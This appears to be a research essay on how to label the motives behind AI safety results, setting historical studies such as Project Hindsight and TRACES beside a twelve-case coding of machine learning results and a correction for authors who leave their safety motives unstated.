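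According to Ringach, about 40% of the articles fell into an "unknown" category. The commenter thought that most of these were basic, since clinical journals are usually easy to recognise. If all of them were, the range would rise from 2–21% to roughly 42–61%. That is an extreme assumption, but it would shift the figures by about 40 percentage points, far more than the difference between any two advances.

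Ringach thought the gaps Smith found in the original study were minor, because other researchers could fill them in and repeat it. He also objected that the 5% cut-off was arbitrary and let in many unimportant papers, and that the method ignored how quickly a paper collected citations. His argument that using more categories automatically lowers the percentage in each is less convincing. Dividing clinical research into three kinds does not move any basic research out of its own category, although the "unknown" category certainly can.

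| Study | Who coded | How far back | What decided the label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | Defense Department scientists and engineers | 1945, or 1935 for science | Aim of the work, its programme or its employer | 0.2% undirected science |
| TRACES | A separate team for each innovation, commissioned by the NSF | 1850s | Researcher's aim, inferred later | About 70% non-mission |
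| Comroe and Dripps | The two researchers, with consultants | No fixed limit | Stated clinical interest, or kind of work | 41% not clinical, 62% basic |
| Grant and colleagues | An automated search of citations | About 17 years | Journal | 2% to 21% basic |

### Lessons for machine learning

Under the employer rule that Hindsight applied to Bell Labs, DeepDream would be directed research because it came from Google, a company with products to improve, whatever interested Mordvintsev and Olah. Under the TRACES definition, it would probably be non-mission research. Someone counting machine learning papers should therefore record the researcher's aim and the employer's or funder's aim in separate columns. They can then choose openly between the two when calculating the total, as the recount in the next section does for the disputed cases.

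Coders should also have no stake in the answer or, if that isn't possible, have opposing stakes. For example, a researcher who objects to requiring theories of impact and a funder who requires them could label the same papers independently. Measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa would show how much the result depends on who does the labelling.

The coders would also need to decide in advance how far back to trace each development and what counts as one event. If they traced jailbreak testing back only to 2017, they would find researchers at OpenAI who were already thinking about safety, but going back to 2013 would also include Szegedy's group, who were not. Counting each finding in Szegedy's paper as a separate event would give undirected research several entries instead of one.

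All three projects, like the payoff record, listed only successes. The Defense Department came closest to measuring a success rate, because it also knew what it had spent. Its research budget was about a third of its budget for exploratory development, the stage that turns ideas into working technology. If science and technology had been equally productive per dollar, science would have produced about 25% of the events instead of 9%. The report suggested that much of what the department paid for as "research" was really technology. The budget and the events had been sorted by different rules, so the comparison could not show whether science was less productive per dollar. An estimate for machine learning would need to classify all the papers by a single rule.

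Machine learning research is in some ways easier to trace than research in these older fields. Fewer than 15 years separate the first work on adversarial examples in neural networks from today's attacks on chatbots, so a study that looks back only a short time leaves out less of the relevant work. Preprints, code, talks and forum posts are dated, and most of the researchers are alive to answer questions, unlike some of those whose work TRACES covered.

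However, the Defense Department's teams found motives hard to determine even after questioning many hundreds of living witnesses about events up to about 20 years old.

Success is also harder to define for safety research. Engineers can measure whether a missile flies farther than its predecessor, and doctors can see whether more premature babies survive. Nobody can yet check whether interpretability has prevented a catastrophe, so the coders would have to agree on which results count as successes before they could trace any of them.

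Such a study would be affordable. Hindsight covered 20 systems and took about 40 person-years of work, which the 2019 comparison priced at roughly $6 million in 2019 dollars. A study of two or three machine learning methods would cost much less.

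## How the choice of label changes the record

### Leech's list and the 70% reply

The closest thing AI safety has to Hindsight or TRACES is a list Gavin Leech compiled in 2020 for the forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, which argues that academics in neighbouring areas do a good deal of useful safety work. The list includes AIXI (2000), a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power; Gödel machines (2003), programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement; and empowerment (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. The other entries are inverse reinforcement learning, adversarial training, imitation learning, two methods by which a program learns from a person's feedback, and Michael Wooldridge's work on the game theory of artificial agents.

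Leech sorted researchers by community, which comes close to labelling them by employer. His "EA safety" group, named after effective altruism, included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, institutes such as MIRI, and independent researchers. He thought perhaps a third of this work happened at universities, but he counted it only as EA safety to avoid double-counting. He put other academic AI researchers in the other group, whatever their private motives. Some people are hard to place under this scheme, such as the academics a commenter mentioned who had received AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 but did not belong to the usual organisations.

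Where the boundary is drawn affects the main objection to Leech's argument, another commenter's guess that the safety community does about 70% of the work when weighted by value. If the university-based third of that community does work as valuable as the rest, counting it as academic lowers the safety community's share to 47% and raises academia's to 53%, with no change in the research itself.

That commenter's reason was that alignment probably needs focused attention, and people trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. Leech had relied on the overlap terms in his formula to account for the benefit of actually trying to solve the problem, but he conceded that this might not be appropriate. His 80% discount allowed for other drawbacks of academic work, such as paperwork and pressure to publish.

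The result depends heavily on that discount. In the earlier invented example of Leech's formula, an 80% discount made 900 academics equivalent to 180 people working directly on AGI. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, since late 2018. On these figures, academia does 180 / (180 + 94), or 66%, of the work. For academia to do only 30%, as the commenter guessed, the discount would have to be nearly 96%, making the 900 academics equivalent to about 40 people. A third commenter could not decide whether working on a relevant topic without knowing about existential risk makes the work 10% or 98% less useful. Academia's share would be 90% with the first discount and 16% with the second.

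So the discount has to be a guess about how much research helps safety when its authors are not trying to, which the payoff record is supposed to establish. Leech wrote that the question of how often scientists solve a problem inadvertently deserved its own post.

He also expected academia to take on more safety work and eventually dwarf the dedicated safety community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI companies increasingly do this work themselves, which one of Leech's commenters had thought plausible. A list compiled now would therefore have to label a lot of research from companies, which often employ both safety and capabilities researchers.

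### Twelve results under four rules

Counting actual payoffs would be better than guessing a discount, but someone would have to label them. The twelve results below come from the disputed areas covered in earlier sections, plus a few from elsewhere. Because the list is illustrative and not a random sample, its percentages show how far a coding rule can change a total, but they are not estimates for machine learning as a whole.

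Each result needs a representative paper. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and entered a method based on them in a competition for locating objects, where it had a 46.4% error rate against the winner's 29.9%. For feature visualisation, the table uses the 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, though there are earlier candidates, including the 2013 paper by Zeiler and Fergus.

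Sparse dictionary learning represents data as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary, and the sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers use do much the same. The method goes back to 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to natural images. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 as a way to model how people and animals learn, and to build programs that copy an expert. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, dates from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, who wanted better scores on reasoning problems. Safety researchers now read those steps for signs of misbehaviour.

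Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio's group both found adversarial examples in 2013. Two groups also produced robustness certificates, the verification proofs that Steinhardt and Riedel argued about. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) wanted classifiers that would hold up even against an attacker who knew everything about them. Two months later, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked whether proofs could end the arms race between attacks and defences. For handwritten digits, they guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error rate above 35%.

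The other papers are Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper for adversarial training, Abadi's for private training, Cao and Yang's for unlearning, Bolukbasi's for removing stereotypes from word embeddings, and Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's 2019 paper for common corruptions.

A coder could label them by any of four rules:

- **Text:** the paper itself gives narrow safety as a reason for the work.
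- **Documented concern:** at least one author had publicly expressed concern about narrow safety by the time the paper came out, whether or not they connected it to this work.
- **Broad safety:** the paper itself gives broad safety as a reason for the work.
- **Counterfactual test:** the result would not have appeared if nobody had worried about advanced AI.

"Yes" means that the coder would label the result safety-motivated, and a question mark means that the label is doubtful.

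| Result | Text | Documented concern | Broad safety | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, 2013 | No | No | No | No |
| Feature visualisation, 2017 | No | Yes | No | No? |
| Sparse dictionary learning, 1996 | No | No | No | No |
| Adversarial examples, 2013 | No | No | No? | No |
| Adversarial training, 2014 | No | No | No | No |
| Robustness certificates, 2017–18 | No | Yes? | Yes | No |
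| Common-corruption tests, 2019 | No? | No? | Yes? | No? |
| Private training, 2016 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unlearning, 2015 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Embedding debiasing, 2016 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | No | No | No | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, 2000 | No | No? | No | No |

The share that a coder would call not safety-motivated varies from 58% to 100%, and from 50% to 100% if the doubtful labels can go either way:

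| Rule | Not safety-motivated | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 12 of 12 (100%) | 92% | 100% |
| Documented concern | 10 of 12 (83%) | 67% | 92% |
| Broad safety | 7 of 12 (58%) | 50% | 67% |
| Counterfactual test | 12 of 12 (100%) | 83% | 100% |

Common-corruption tests are hard to classify under every rule. Hendrycks and Dietterich's abstract mentions safety-critical applications, which probably means uses such as driving. Dietterich co-wrote an article on public fears about AI in 2015, but it mostly dealt with nearer-term risks such as software errors and cyberattacks. Riedel thought that Hendrycks's papers would have appeared anyway, while Steinhardt rejected that as a test.

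Inverse reinforcement learning is hard to classify by documented concern because the textbook Russell published with Peter Norvig in 1995 included a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded. Certificates are also hard to classify this way because there are two papers. Steinhardt, who co-wrote one, had already co-written *Concrete Problems*, but there is no known evidence of a similar concern from Wong and Kolter, who wrote the other. The counterfactual test is unusually easy to apply to certificates, because Wong and Kolter's would still have appeared in November 2017 if Steinhardt had never worried about advanced AI.

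Adversarial examples are doubtful under broad safety only because Biggio's group had a security reason and Szegedy's did not. Feature visualisation is a "yes" under documented concern because that rule requires only that an author was worried. A coder who wanted proof that the worry led to the article would add a question mark, and one who chose an earlier paper, such as Zeiler's, would write "no" and raise the share from 83% to 92%. Goodfellow had moved to OpenAI by the time the paper he co-wrote on private training appeared, but the table does not count this because a job is weaker evidence than a statement.

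The date limit in the documented-concern rule matters more than any of these doubts. In his post, Leech listed influential researchers who had supported work on AI safety by 2020, often only verbally, including Russell and Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the Szegedy paper. Goodfellow publicly linked adversarial examples to AI safety in 2017, and Hendrycks later worked on keeping weapons knowledge out of models. If a coder accepted concern expressed at any date, at least seven of the twelve results would count as safety-motivated, and the non-safety share would fall to 42% or less. Most of those seven would be misclassified, because a researcher's later concern cannot have motivated an earlier paper.

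Someone also has to decide whether each result belongs on the list. Private training and certificates for small changes to images have done little so far for narrow safety. Leaving them off the list raises the documented-concern share from 83% to 90%.

Only saliency maps, sparse dictionary learning, adversarial training, and chain-of-thought prompting are labeled "not safety-motivated" under every rule without a question mark. They are the clearest examples to cite for research without a safety motive, though not all of them came from curiosity.

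### Correcting for authors who say nothing

The text rule produced twelve "no" labels, although at least one of the papers had an author with a publicly documented concern about safety. A coder who relies on text will misclassify every safety-motivated author who doesn't state that motive in the paper. If the coder knows how often this happens, they can apply a standard correction.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual solution in 1978, and researchers who use language models as graders have taken it up. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from a simple accounting equation. Here, "not safety-motivated" plays the part of the disease:

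q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The true share of papers without a safety motive is p, and the observed share is q. Se is the chance that the coder correctly labels a paper without a safety motive, and Sp is the chance that the coder correctly labels one with a safety motive. The first term covers papers that really lack the motive, and the second covers safety-motivated papers that the coder missed. Solving for p gives

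p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose that nobody claims a safety motive falsely, so Se = 1, and that half of safety-motivated papers say nothing about it, so Sp = 0.5. If the coder labels 75% of the payoff record "not safety-motivated", the true share is

p = (0.75 + 0.5 − 1) / (1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%

In a list of twelve, the coder would have found nine results without a safety motive and three with one, when there were really six of each. The same 75% means very different things at other rates of silence:

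| Safety-motivated papers that say nothing | True non-safety share, if the observed share is 75% |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 75% | 0% |
| 80% | −25% |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, for medical tests, that the formula produces a negative share whenever the observed share is lower than the rate of false positives. Since a negative share is impossible, an observed share of 75% means that, apart from chance, no more than 75% of safety-motivated authors can have kept quiet about their motivation.

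The formula is also less reliable when silence is common. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the small denominator, which magnifies any error in the numerator. If 25% of safety-motivated authors say nothing, raising the observed share from 75% to 80% raises the corrected share from 67% to 73%. If 70% say nothing, the same change raises it from 17% to 33%. In a list of twelve, a single result changes the observed share by about eight points, which is more than the five-point change in these examples.

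False claims of a safety motive push the estimate the other way. If one in ten authors without the motive claims it to please a funder, Se falls to 0.9, and the corrected share in the main example rises from 50% to 63%. This probably matters more for recent papers than for older ones.

Researchers can rely on the formula when they have measured Se and Sp. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents and found them in 26.1%. In a check of 200 add-ons, the classifier caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and cleared 129 of the 137 safe ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the corrected figure was 26.5%. Nobody has a comparable set of machine learning papers whose private motives are known. An anonymous survey of authors might come close, if they remembered their motives accurately and had no reason to make them look better.

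Applying a single rate of unstated safety motivation to every field would probably be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, warns that correcting for labeling errors goes wrong if the error rates in the checked sample differ from those in the whole collection. Fairness researchers nearly always state the harm they want to prevent, while interpretability researchers in 2015 had reasons not to mention AGI, so a correction based on fairness papers would miss most of the unstated safety motivation in interpretability.

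The formula cannot help with the text column in the twelve-case table, because when q is 100% and Se is 1, p is 100% at any rate of silence. Suppose that half of such results are safety-motivated and 90% of those authors don't say so. Each paper then has a 95% chance of looking like non-safety research, and the chance that all twelve do is 0.95¹², or 54%. If only half of those authors are silent, the chance is 0.75¹², or about 3%. The twelve "no" labels are good evidence about motives only if most safety-motivated authors would have spoken up. Neither of the papers with a "yes" under documented concern gives narrow safety as its reason, which suggests that silence was common.

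### The failures need labels too

The share of payoffs from each group does not show which group is better at producing them, because one group is much larger. Suppose that 90% of all machine learning papers have no safety motive. If 75% of the payoffs come from those papers, they produce fewer than their share. The relative rate is

R = [s / (1 − s)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where s is the non-safety share of payoffs and b is the non-safety share of all papers. With s at 75% and b at 90%, R = 3 / 9, so a paper without a safety motive is one third as likely to pay off as a paper with one. If s falls to 50% after correcting for silence, R = 1 / 9.

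But this second figure corrects only the payoffs. Silent authors also wrote papers that never helped anyone, and the coder mislabelled those as well. If half of safety-motivated papers say nothing, an observed 90% for the whole literature means a true 80%. Correcting both shares gives R = 1 / 4. For 1,000 papers with twelve payoffs, the three calculations are:

| | Without a safety motive | With a safety motive | Relative rate |
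|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9 payoffs from 900 papers (1%) | 3 from 100 (3%) | 1/3 |
| Payoffs corrected | 6 from 900 (0.67%) | 6 from 100 (6%) | 1/9 |
| Payoffs and all papers corrected | 6 from 800 (0.75%) | 6 from 200 (3%) | 1/4 |

Correcting the labels of only the successful papers doubles the apparent success rate of safety-motivated research. People are likely to make this mistake when they rely on interviews, because interviewers seek out researchers whose work succeeded. Someone who learns that a celebrated paper's author was privately worried about AGI will reclassify the paper as safety-motivated, but nobody asks researchers whose papers from the same conference were forgotten.

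The 90% is a convenient round number, but published counts are similar. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It counts 2,182 as safety in the narrow sense and 4,226 as ethics, a combined 9.2%, which leaves about 91% as neither. But the "neither" group includes work on robustness and explanation for ordinary models, so a coder using a broad definition of safety would put fewer than 91% of the papers there.

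If only narrow safety papers count as safety, the non-safety share is 97%. If 75% of the payoffs came from that 97%, non-safety papers would be about a tenth as likely to pay off as safety papers. This ratio also depends on the cut-off for a safety paper. The first pass in *Whose Safety?* flagged 3,172 papers as safety, and the second removed those where safety was only a side note. A second model agreed on whether to keep a paper 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46. Keeping all 3,172 would raise the relative payoff rate of non-safety papers from about a tenth to about a seventh.

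The choice of year matters even more, because narrow safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. With a 75% share of payoffs, the relative rate is about 1/68 using the 2020 figure and 1/5 using the 2025 figure. Research takes years to prove useful, and all twelve results in the earlier table appeared by 2022, so the comparison should use papers from the same years as the payoffs. For most of the twelve, those were years when hardly any papers at the main conferences were about narrow safety. The count is also based on titles and abstracts, so it measures topic more than motive and misses private motives in both successful and unsuccessful papers.

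A group of papers can have a low rate of useful results per paper and still produce a large total. In the uncorrected example, papers without a safety motive are one third as likely as safety-motivated papers to produce a useful result, but they produce nine of the twelve. A historian asking where useful ideas came from would look at those nine. A funder choosing between two projects cares more about the rates and how valuable each result is.

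### What each claim needs from the labels

People use the payoff record to support three claims, and each claim needs a different label. The same discovery about a researcher's motives can therefore weaken one claim and strengthen another.

The claim that undirected research often turns out to help safety is about what researchers were trying to do, so a coder needs their actual reasons, including private ones. If Olah had AI safety partly in mind when he worked on feature visualisation in 2017, that work was not undirected, even if the article didn't mention safety. The text rule is therefore too generous to the claim, because it would count such work as undirected. The counterfactual test is also too generous, because a paper that others would soon have written can still come from someone who chose the topic out of worry about advanced AI.

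Lacking a safety motive also does not make research undirected. Wei's group wanted higher scores, Abadi's wanted to protect personal data, and Goodfellow's adversarial training paper reported lower error rates as a main benefit. Perhaps three or four of the twelve results came mainly from wanting to understand something: sparse dictionary learning, adversarial examples, feature visualisation, and possibly saliency maps. Five of the twelve, including adversarial examples and feature visualisation, involved researchers at Google, so a coder who followed Hindsight's treatment of Bell Labs would call those directed too, leaving only one or two undirected results.

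Saying that papers without a safety motive "often" produce benefits then requires a rate. In the example with 1,000 papers, 0.75% to 1% of those without a safety motive did. Whether that is often enough depends on the size of the benefits, and if a fund had money for 20 such projects, most likely none would produce any.

A rule requiring a written theory of impact would have blocked useful work only if the researchers could not have written an acceptable one at the time. Their motives are only indirect evidence of whether they could have. Chain-of-thought prompting is a "no" under all four rules, but it is weak evidence that such a rule would have blocked useful work. Wei and colleagues pointed out that the written steps show people how a model might have reached its answer and give them a chance to find where it went wrong, so they could have given a funder a reasonable account of how the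 work might help safety.

Olshausen and Field's work is better evidence. Nobody in 1996 could have explained how a theory of the visual cortex would help people inspect language models, which did not yet exist in anything like their present form. Bolukbasi's group probably could not have explained how concept erasure would later be used against emergent misalignment, either. But nobody proposes to make neuroscientists write theories of impact for AI safety, and Olshausen and Field could have given a good one for neuroscience. These examples support the claim only if safety researchers sometimes do work whose benefits are equally hard to see in advance.

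A private safety motive can support this second claim even though it weakens the first. Suppose a researcher in 2014 studies the inside of neural networks because she fears that future systems will deceive people, and her department requires every proposal to explain its practical benefit. If she gives her real reason, the reviewers will call it science fiction. If she leaves it out, the proposal will seem to have no practical benefit. The requirement blocks her project even though her research was never undirected. Anthropic's co-founders have described a climate that makes such a case believable.

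A researcher who kept a safety motive private already had the beginnings of a theory of impact, and she could have written it down if someone sympathetic had asked. She kept quiet because of her audience. The people who ask for theories of impact today are mostly safety funders and supervisors, who would have welcomed the worry that her department found embarrassing. Evidence of a private motive is therefore a reason to think the work would have met their requirement, which counts against the claim that it would have failed.

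The reply is weaker when the motive is only a hunch. Someone can believe that understanding neural networks will make AI safer without being able to say who would use the results, or how. The 2015 DeepDream article contained only the general idea of checking what a network had learned, and Hubinger's account of how Olah hoped to audit dangerous models came out in 2019. A funder who wanted only a plausible connection would probably have accepted the 2015 version, while one who wanted every step might not. A label for motive cannot test the claim. A coder would need to reconstruct the best proposal the researchers could have written at the start and have it judged by people who do not know what happened next.

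Supporting the claim that safety-motivated researchers choose no better topics than other researchers requires comparing success rates per paper, with the same rule applied to successes and failures. Leech's figures show how demanding the comparison is. He credited two results to the safety community, which had 94 people on the Alignment Forum, and nine to academics, who numbered 84,000 or more. To match the safety community's rate per person, the academics would need roughly 1,800 to 2,200 results. The gap is even wider because their nine results span two decades, while the safety community's two span a single year. Even a tenfold undercount would not close it.

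However, the safety community had a large part in deciding what counted as a payoff, so the gap does not show that safety researchers chose better topics. Members of the community read each other's papers, build on them, and recognise their value quickly, while a similar result in a statistics journal may go unnoticed for years or be reinvented under another name. Another possible explanation is that safety researchers are more likely to follow a result through to an application. A fairer test would have coders judge how much each paper has helped safety without seeing its authors, their employer, or the venue, and only then label its motive. The sample would also include randomly selected papers that nobody has cited as a success.
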